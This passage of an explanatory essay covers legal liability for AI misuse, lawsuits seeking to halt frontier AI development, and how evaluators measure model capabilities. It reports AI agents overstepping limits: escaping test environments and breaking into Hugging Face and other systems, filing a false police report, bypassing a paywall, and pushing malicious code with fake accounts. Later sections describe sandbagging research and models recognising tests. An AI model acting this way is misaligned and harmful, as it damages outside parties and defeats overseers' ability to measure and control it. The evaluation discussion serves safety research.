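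The FTC therefore could not support its claim about the tool's "likely only use." The comparison with pencils is also unconvincing, because a pencil maker has no record of what its customers write, while Rytr had a record of one customer generating 39,200 handbag reviews in a month. Ferguson accepted that a supplier is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive. The FTC might have had a stronger case if it had used Rytr's records to show what the company knew about its heaviest users and asked for limits on bulk generation.

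### What the reversal binds

In December 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the FTC's first action to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. Rytr agreed to the change.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives a legal reason as well as a political one for setting aside the order against Rytr. It lists three situations in which the FTC and the courts have accepted the "means and instrumentalities" theory: a company gives sellers deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that the customer will break the law. The commissioners found that the facts alleged against Rytr fit none of these situations and that the complaint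 did not adequately allege that injury was likely.

The decision frees Rytr from the ban and shows other companies how the present FTC interprets the law. No court reviewed the original order or its reversal, so neither is a judicial precedent. A later commission could return to the 2024 view if it explained why. State attorneys general can still bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws, although some of those laws direct judges to give weight to the FTC's interpretations. People who post fake reviews remain liable, and the FTC said it would continue to pursue those who use AI to break the law.

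The reversal leaves open the possibility that a capability for harm can be enough for liability. The commissioners still accept that a company may not supply an inherently deceptive product, and they did not require proof that someone has already used such a product to deceive.

### Terrorists at a nuclear plant

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of projects they approve. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether this includes the effects of a hypothetical terrorist attack on a nuclear site.

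*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) concerned a new storage facility for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to study a terrorist attack on the facility for four reasons: the possibility was too remote from its decision to grant a licence, the risk could not be quantified, the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and a public review was the wrong place to discuss security. The Ninth Circuit rejected all four. The judges found it difficult to reconcile the NRC's claim that an attack was merely speculative with its extensive efforts to protect nuclear sites from terrorists. They also held that an agency can assess a risk without quantifying it.

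Three years later, New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek reactor before renewing its licence. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), the Third Circuit held that the agency did not have to. The Act covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the agency's decision. An attack would require terrorists to act and the government bodies responsible for stopping them to fail, and the judges thought this broke the connection.

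The cases differed in that Diablo Canyon involved a new structure and Oyster Creek an existing one. The Third Circuit also noted that the NRC had already compared the effects of sabotage with those of a severe accident. But it openly disagreed with the Ninth Circuit. The courts differed over whether a criminal's free choice makes a danger too remote for the law to consider, and neither calculated how likely an attack was. The question of free choice is also the main obstacle for the hospital that fears Model M.

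The Third Circuit's view is probably now the safer one to rely on, because in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies about how far to trace a project's effects. Still, it is easier to justify making someone study an uncertain danger than making them pay damages for it, and the Ninth Circuit had required only study. It ordered the NRC to consider an attack but did not forbid the facility. The NRC considered one, concluded that the environmental effects would not be significant, and won when the same group sued again.

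### When misuse counts against an AI developer

The *Sony* test would favour the developer of Model M, because people can use a general-purpose model for thousands of lawful tasks. A plaintiff might try to define the product more narrowly, as the FTC did when it treated Rytr's review feature separately from the other 42. That would be easier if the developer sold a special version for breaking into networks. But nearly all dangerous capabilities have a substantial lawful use, and even this version would have one, because security firms break into their clients' networks with permission to find weaknesses.

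It also matters what the developer knows. It knows from testing that Model M can break into a network, and it may know from experience that some customers will try. Under *Smith & Wesson*, neither would make it an accomplice. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers may also see that a particular account is attacking a particular hospital. It would then know far more than Cox did, and if it kept serving that account, a judge could more easily infer that it meant to help. A developer that publishes its model's weights usually won't learn who is misusing them. The law may therefore treat a company that can see misuse more harshly than one that has made itself unable to see or stop it.

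Intent is the hardest thing to prove against an ordinary developer. Refusal training and a policy against hacking are evidence that the developer does not want people to misuse its model, just as Cox's warnings were evidence that it did not want its customers to infringe. Advertising the model to criminals would be evidence of intent, as would giving a suspicious customer discounts for buying more, which the drug seller did in *Direct Sales*.

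These rules do little about a capability that nobody has misused, because there is usually no wrong that the developer could have assisted. The FTC Act is an exception, since it covers injury that is only likely. After an attack, the hospital could also sue the developer for its own carelessness in releasing Model M without adequate safeguards. Federal law largely barred Mexico from bringing this kind of claim against gun makers, but Congress has given AI developers no similar immunity. The hospital would have to prove negligence, but not that the developer wanted the attack to happen. The nine simulated break-ins would be useful evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

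## Lawsuits to stop AI development before a catastrophe

The hospital's best chance of winning against Model M's developer comes after an attack. Since 2025, however, other plaintiffs have asked American judges to keep AI products off the market or to stop companies from building new models, largely because of disasters that have not happened. A Hawaii lawyer sought such an order in federal court and lost for lack of standing. Florida and four nonprofits later sought similar orders in state courts, where Article III's standing requirement does not apply. By then AI agents had broken into real computer systems, so the later plaintiffs could cite actual incidents as well as predictions.

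### "Could" and "may" in Hawaii

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer, spent two years trying to get Hawaii's legislature to regulate AI. After his proposals failed early on, he sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025, representing himself. He wanted a judge to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it showed it had comprehensive safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt called this a pause and listed conditions for ending it, such as OpenAI restoring its promise to devote 20% of its resources to safety research.

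Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) in September. Hunt had made five claims under state law. One relied on the public trust doctrine, which requires Hawaii to conserve its natural resources. Otake rejected that claim permanently because the duty falls on the state and OpenAI is a private company. She dismissed the other four (public nuisance, defective design, negligent design and failure to warn) because Hunt lacked standing, without deciding whether they had merit.

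Otake quoted eight of the harms Hunt alleged and emphasised the tentative word in each. Hunt had claimed, for example, that professional jobs "could" disappear and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. She held that these harms were not "certainly impending" and depended on a chain of possibilities, as in *Clapper*.

Writing "will" instead of "could" would not have saved Hunt's complaint, because a judge at this stage accepts alleged facts but not bare conclusions. Hunt had alleged no facts about how likely the harms were or when they would occur. The harms also had little to do with him in particular. An employee whose boss planned to replace her with ChatGPT next month could at least have alleged a personal and imminent loss. Otake applied only the stricter of the Supreme Court's two tests, but allegations this general would probably have failed the "substantial risk" test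 too.

Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety set him apart from other residents, and cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he read as giving standing to people with technical knowledge and long involvement in an issue. Otake replied that federal courts apply a stricter rule. She relied partly on a 1988 Ninth Circuit decision that a man's "computer expertise" did not give him a personal stake in a dispute.

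Finally, Otake held that the order Hunt wanted might not help, because other companies with comparable systems could continue to operate in Hawaii. Hunt answered that OpenAI dominated the market. But OpenAI's market share matters less than whether its customers would switch to other AI products. Suppose OpenAI accounts for 60% of the risk from AI in Hawaii. The order would remove all of that 60% if its users gave up AI altogether, but only 12% of the total risk if four in five of them switched to equally risky products.

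Hunt also cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where a partial reduction in risk had been enough for standing. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had given people a right to challenge the agency's decision. Courts relax the usual requirements for plaintiffs with such a right, but Hunt had none. A plaintiff who fears a capability that only one company's model has would have a better answer to the objection about competitors, at least until the competitors caught up.

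In *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California had been less patient with a similar complaint, which combined legal claims with warnings about what AI might do to humanity. The judge accepted that the technology might raise grave concerns but told the plaintiffs that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting."

Otake gave Hunt until October 8 to revise his complaint. Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported the following week that OpenAI was making the same two objections: that the feared harms were not injuries and that an order against one company would not prevent them.

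Hunt might have had standing in a Hawaii state court, if he was right about the state's precedents. His case could be heard in federal court only because he and OpenAI came from different states. If he had sued in state court and OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, the federal court would have sent it back for lack of Article III standing rather than dismissed it.

### Florida's lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint runs to more than 80 pages and makes ten claims. They include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which carries penalties of up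 to $10,000 per violation.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman initially focused mainly on injuries that the state alleges had already happened. Florida accuses them of aiding mass shooters, encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicting minors, while advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state also sought an order against collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. No court has ruled on whether the accusations are true.

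The state tried to keep the case out of federal court. It disclaimed every federal cause of action and said it cited federal statutes only as evidence of public policy. The case went to federal court anyway, but a judge there sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state judge for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the other requests, which include keeping minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stopping OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety. The state also wants to limit the chatbot's human-like manner and the ways it prolongs conversations.

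Florida's argument for the ban on new models relies heavily on statements by people in the industry. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica report, quotes the state's claim that the defendants themselves "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." For example, Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, had written of a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". About 1,300 AI industry employees had also signed a letter calling for enforced slowdowns if necessary.

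That exaggerates what OpenAI had agreed to. A company can want rules for everyone and still oppose an order that binds only itself, since its competitors would keep working. In Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the company would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models and announced that it would resume only after adding safeguards and improving alignment, meaning how reliably its models act as intended. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the pause after "Florida's filing". But Walker and Lotz described the pause as already announced on the day of the motion, so the motion probably did not cause it.

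The pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, but a court would not usually treat it as ending the dispute, because OpenAI could start training again whenever it chose. OpenAI wants to decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough, while Florida wants an outsider to approve them. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight states had filed a separate suit against OpenAI in October, according to Bot Mutiny.

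### What an attorney general does not have to prove

Florida's constitution, unlike Article III, does not confine its courts to "cases" and "controversies", and the Florida Supreme Court has described the state's standing doctrine as less rigid than the federal one. Unlike a private plaintiff, Uthmeier also does not need to show a personal injury, because Florida law authorises his office to enforce the consumer protection act and to bring common-law claims in the public interest.

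The rules for injunctions are also less demanding for Uthmeier. A private party who wants a temporary injunction in Florida generally has to pass a test much like the one in *Winter*, which includes showing irreparable harm. But the consumer protection act lets the attorney general seek an order against anyone who has violated it or is *likely* to. Florida courts have also presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce laws that protect public health, safety or welfare, as an appeals court did in *Ware v. Polk County* (2005). If the judge applied that presumption, Uthmeier could proceed without estimating how likely the harm is, which the hospital cannot do.

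He would still need to show that OpenAI probably broke the law, and that the order he wants fits the violation. If OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT's safety, an order to stop deceiving them would fit, but a ban on new models would not, because a company can stop making false claims about its products without ceasing to develop them. Florida's act also directs judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of federal consumer law. OpenAI could therefore cite the FTC's reversal of the Rytr order, in which the agency found that its own complaint had not adequately alleged likely injury.

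The ban on new models depends more on the public nuisance claim. Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", but it must prove an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. A judge might resist, as Florida courts did in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), when Miami-Dade County asked a court to make gun manufacturers redesign their products. An appeals court upheld the dismissal and objected that the county was trying to regulate guns through the judiciary.

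OpenAI has much more control over its models than a gun maker has over a gun it has sold, because it runs them on its own servers and can change them or switch them off. That control helps Florida argue causation, but it does not resolve the objection that judges would be acting as regulators. To ban models without "third-party approved" guardrails, someone would have to choose the third party, decide what it should test and define what counts as a new model. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so the judge could not leave those choices for later.

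OpenAI could also object to one state controlling work done elsewhere. In June, Florida asked the court to stop unlawful practices "in the State of Florida". OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and an order against developing new models would affect customers everywhere. Florida has an obvious interest in what the company sells to Floridians, but a weaker claim to control what its engineers build in California.

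### When the agents got out

Between Hunt's lawsuit and Florida's motion, several AI agents acted outside tests in ways that earlier plaintiffs could only have predicted. The best-documented incident began in July 2026, when agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in, so a plaintiff does not need anonymous reports to show that it happened. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed for the four nonprofits, alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI did not find out until days later.

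The plaintiffs in both state cases cite further incidents, mostly from press reports. Florida lists an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes code, and attempts to hack US government websites. The nonprofits say that an agent tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library, and that Anthropic models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia vote-count data.

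The nonprofits accuse an OpenAI agent of gaining access to an Australian government "healthcare database", while Stan describes the same incident as involving a Medicare statistics portal. A court would need to know what information the agent obtained, since access to patient records would be more serious than access to published totals.

Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour, ranging from bypassing guardrails to hijacking websites. Most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Florida treats the total as evidence of widespread danger, but the total could also reflect the vast number of tasks that agents carry out. Nobody can calculate the rate of harm per task without knowing how many tasks there were and how many incidents were serious.

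Even so, the incidents change the legal argument in three ways. They show that some capabilities are no longer latent, because agents have used them against real targets. They are also evidence of propensity, since nobody had asked the agents to attack these outsiders. Most importantly, if the developer's own agent breaks into the hospital's network during a training run, the developer can no longer blame a criminal's decision for the harm.

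An organisation that had to repair its systems after such a break-in would have an ordinary injury and could seek damages in federal court. An injunction would be harder to get. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had stopped Adolph Lyons over a burned-out tail light and choked him until he passed out. The Supreme Court held that he could sue for damages but lacked standing to seek an injunction against chokeholds, because he had not shown that officers would probably choke him again. Hugging Face would similarly have to show that another break-in was likely.

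For an organisation that no agent has attacked, the numbers are worse. Suppose agents break into 50 of a country's million comparable organisations each year, choosing them at random. A particular hospital then faces an annual risk of 1 in 20,000. But if one state contains 5% of those organisations, the chance that at least one of them suffers a break-in that year is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The attorney general can act for all the hospitals without predicting which one will be harmed. An association of hospitals would have trouble making the same argument in federal court after *Summers*, because it would have to identify the member that faced the harm.

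The incidents support an order to secure test environments and report escapes much better than they support an end to development. A break-in at a code-sharing service is good evidence that there will be more break-ins, but little evidence of whether an agent could or would shut down a city's water supply. Florida conceded in its motion that nothing like that had happened "yet", crediting "the grace of the Almighty".

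### Four nonprofits in San Francisco

On November 12, 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the San Francisco Superior Court to freeze the development of the most advanced AI models. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together. This partly avoids the objection that defeated Hunt, because customers could not switch from one defendant to another, but they could still switch to a developer outside the case, including one abroad.

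The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under the first of those words, a plaintiff can use a violation of some other law as the basis for the claim. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- making AI systems that improve themselves, with each version helping to build the next;
- trying to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks (artificial general intelligence) or far surpasses them (superintelligence);
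- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The claim about hacking has the clearest legal basis, because California already makes it a crime to access a computer knowingly and without permission. But the companies could argue that they did not know what their agents were doing, and the nonprofits' allegation that OpenAI took days to notice would support that argument. The first two practices are much harder to call unlawful. No statute forbids a company from building a self-improving system, so the nonprofits rely on a broader rule, arguing that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance.

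Like Florida, the nonprofits quote the industry's leaders. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at roughly 25%. They also quote Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. Hunt had used the same remark in his essay and admitted that Altman was probably joking.

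The nonprofits say that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares to the public, warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers review such filings closely, so this is better evidence than a joke. But companies have a reason to list every conceivable risk in them, because investors can sue over a danger the company left out. The warning is also about how large the harm could be, and Amodei's estimate is about AI as a whole. Neither gives a probability that a particular defendant's next model will cause a disaster, which is closer to what a judge would need.

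### Lost money or property

The nonprofits do not need Article III standing in a California court, but the Unfair Competition Law has its own standing rule. Until 2004, anyone could sue under it on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers abused this by demanding settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which lets a private plaintiff sue only after suffering an "injury in fact" and losing money or property because of the unfair practice. They deliberately took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law. California's attorney general and certain local prosecutors can still sue without showing a loss.

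A judge may stop a company that merely proposes to engage in unfair competition, but a private plaintiff must already have lost something. Someone who fears extinction has no such loss to show the court.

In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation's staff time could count as lost money or property. A doctors' association had objected to an insurer's policy of discouraging referrals to certain clinics, and estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding. The time could count because the association had spent it protecting an existing mission from the policy, and the work was separate from preparing the lawsuit.

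The decision gives the nonprofits a plausible route to standing. The Alliance for Secure AI, for instance, could cite staff time spent responding to agent break-ins, but not the cost of suing. Its argument would be stronger if it tied those hours to specific acts by each defendant, because such a group would campaign about AI in general anyway.

Federal law is stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that medical groups opposed to an abortion drug could not create standing by spending money on research and public education about the drug. This resembles *Clapper*'s rule against manufactured standing. The AI companies may urge California's courts to follow the federal rule, since Proposition 64 borrowed the federal phrase. But the California Supreme Court interprets California statutes, and its *Aetna* decision binds the judge in San Francisco.

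Public nuisance raises a similar problem. In California, a private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has harmed that person in a special way. The nonprofits may be able to avoid this rule by using nuisance as the unlawful practice in an unfair-competition claim, though the defendants will probably object that this evades it.

By November 13, none of the defendants had answered the complaint in court. This had little significance, because California normally gives a defendant 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately respond to Reuters.

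The defendants' best argument may be that a judge should leave this decision to the legislature. California courts can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to take over an agency's work or settle complicated economic policy, and a freeze on frontier AI would require both. The companies can add that California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which makes sense only if lawmakers expected development to continue. OpenAI made a federal version of this argument against Hunt, calling AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president, but Otake did not need to decide it.

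This argument is much weaker against a narrow order. Judges regularly tell companies to secure dangerous property, and they could require a developer to isolate its test environments from the internet without deciding whether humanity should build superintelligence.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a suit that instead accuses the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which reduced the value of customers' subscriptions. A subscriber who lost a few dollars to a slowdown could find it easier to get into federal court than Hunt, who feared irreversible harm to his state, because paying for a service and getting less than one was owed is a familiar financial injury. The subscribers would still have to prove that an agreement existed and that it broke the law.

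## How evaluators find out what a model can do

Florida and the four nonprofits argue that future models could cause a disaster, relying mainly on statements by people in the AI industry. Test results are better evidence of what a particular model can do, but they depend on how hard the evaluator works to get the model to succeed. Researchers call this work *capability elicitation*. For Model M, it would include everything the testers did to get nine successful break-ins out of ten.

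### From a feared harm to a test result

The evaluator first has to define the harmful task. "Hacking a hospital" is too vague, because the result depends on whether the attacker starts with a stolen password, how well the hospital defends itself and how much a person helps the model. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability settles some of these points by specifying well-defended targets and no human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

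Nobody can responsibly run that test on a working hospital, so the evaluator chooses a proxy, a safer task that needs similar skills. The proxy may be attacking a simulated network for hacking, or laboratory work with a harmless virus for biological weapons.

The evaluator then tries to improve the model's score by rewriting the prompt, adding software tools, allowing more time and attempts, and sometimes fine-tuning the model on examples of the task. When AISI compared two cyber ranges across seven models and 122 runs, it gave its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. This access also let some agents act against real outsiders. Evaluators usually turn off the safeguards too, since a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls this standard practice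 for cyber evaluations.

Finally, the evaluator states a bound on the model's capabilities. A success establishes a lower bound, because the model can do at least that much. To establish an upper bound, the evaluator needs both a failure and a reason to think better elicitation would not have helped.

In June 2026, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated before could solve, and METR would have needed harder tasks to set an upper bound on what it could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on other evidence, including past trends, some information from Anthropic and the model's poor choices on an open-ended research task.

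### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all of *k* attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will probably fail a single test, but it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 63% chance in 100. This matters because a criminal may need only one success.

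The same formula shows how little an evaluator learns from a run of failures. If a model fails *n* times in a row, the usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10 failures, the model could still have a success rate of roughly 26%, and after 100 failures, it could still have a rate of 3%.

At a 3% success rate, a criminal who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same is true whenever the criminal and the evaluator make the same number of attempts, because the two calculations use the same equation. A test record with no successes is therefore reassuring only about people who will try far fewer times than the evaluator did. To be 95% confident that a criminal making 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, the evaluator would need about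 60,000 failures in a row. At $168 a run, a realistic price for a long hacking test, that would cost about $10 million.

In practice, repeated attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks some essential piece of knowledge may fail on its hundredth attempt for the same reason as on its first. Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which one worked. A hacker knows at once whether a password opens an account, while a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed.

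A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only the set-up the evaluator tested. On AISI's 32-step attack, for example, a larger token budget turned failures into successes.

Small samples can also mislead when the model succeeds. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed that 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The later version may well be better, but these numbers alone are weak evidence of it because the confidence intervals overlap widely. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the early version and from 26% to 88% for the later one.

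### Twelve runs on one network

AISI meant its Zero Energy range to be much harder than its earlier ranges. Unlike those, it had no weak path for models to find. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. To get in, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

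Constantin gives the results of the December 2026 report:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Long tasks exaggerate differences in skill, so the change from no successes to nothing but successes may reflect only a modest gain in reliability at each step. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole attack in about 3% of runs. At 99% per step it will succeed in 72% of runs, and at 99.9% in 97%. It is therefore risky for a developer to infer from a failed test that the next model will fail too.

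Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network under these conditions. But AISI tested only one network, so the result is much weaker evidence about how many other networks the model could break into.

The conditions also favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The absence of defenders may matter a lot, because a real security team would test the model's skill at evasion. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra a set of narrower challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% at both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% at evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

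Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", although the same model got through AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be right, because the two evaluators used different targets and set-ups. The difference means that "hardened" is too imprecise for a rule or a safety claim to depend on.

### Models that hide what they can do

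These calculations are valid only if the model is trying to succeed. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could fail every test and still have the ability. More attempts would not reveal the ability if the model held back each time.

Researchers study this problem by training models to hide an ability and then trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden skill without the password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance, but it sometimes improved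 the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

These experiments are a good reason to include fine-tuning in a serious evaluation. They are less informative about a model that starts to hide its abilities without anyone training it to, because the hiding might be harder to undo. Fine-tuning also requires someone who can demonstrate the task or at least recognise a correct answer, and evaluators may have no such person when they are looking for an ability that no human has.

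Another approach is to read the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes METR using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and METR also found many cases of cheating this way. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about anything that might make the results misleading. These checks work only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing and the developer answers accurately.

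Anthropic treats hidden ability as a central issue in its safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report acknowledges in its list of limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, and that the models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of propensity. AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 had been the most aggressive model in AISI's tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. Only improved training would give much reason to expect the same behaviour in ordinary use.

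### Do models help novices in a laboratory?

Researchers measure *uplift*, or how much a model helps people with a task such as laboratory work, because the model's score on a biology exam does not show this. They usually give one group of people the model and compare them with a group that has only the internet.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The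 staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference on this measure.

The models may still have made some difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

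The researchers therefore combined the data from all the tasks in a later analysis. They estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could moderately hinder novices or more than double their success rate. Some details suggest a real benefit. The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), finished that task about six days sooner, and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

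An uplift trial measures something different from elicitation because its participants are not experts at getting the best out of a model. Two in five participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The trial is a good guide to what a typical novice could do with those models, but Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. It ended in August 2025, so most of its models were more than a year older than the ones AISI tested on Zero Energy.

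### Protections without proof

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before these questions are answered. Many have adopted capability thresholds in their safety policies, and some now apply the extra safeguards tied to a threshold whenever they cannot show that a model is below it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added filters against dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights. Its policy required stronger protections like these for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do so, but it said that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one of its trials, people who used the model to write plans for acquiring such weapons scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

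OpenAI followed the same reasoning in 2026. It could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability, so it scaled up its safeguard testing. By the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, the company had settled on a definite "Critical" rating, and AISI considered the Zero Energy results consistent with it. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the safeguards would have come later than the capability.

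The hospital had to show in court that an attack was likely, but a developer that follows this rule has to find good evidence that its model is not dangerous enough to need protection. Reversing the burden in this way is easier to justify for a filter, which can block some legitimate work but is simple to remove, than for an order to stop building models.

The rule becomes harder to apply as models become too capable for the tests. If METR's hardest tasks cannot show what Mythos 5 is unable to do, a developer using similar tasks can rarely rule out a capability. It must then either apply the protections to every strong model or decide on other grounds. Anthropic's August report also changed two of its thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but the change makes its older and newer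 assurances harder to compare.

### How far to trust the results

AI companies can fairly object that tests without safeguards overstate the danger from a product that has them. Evaluators reply that they are measuring what the model itself can do. OpenAI itself says that AISI disabled the cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability". That capability matters if someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards, while the danger from the public product also depends on how often the safeguards fail.

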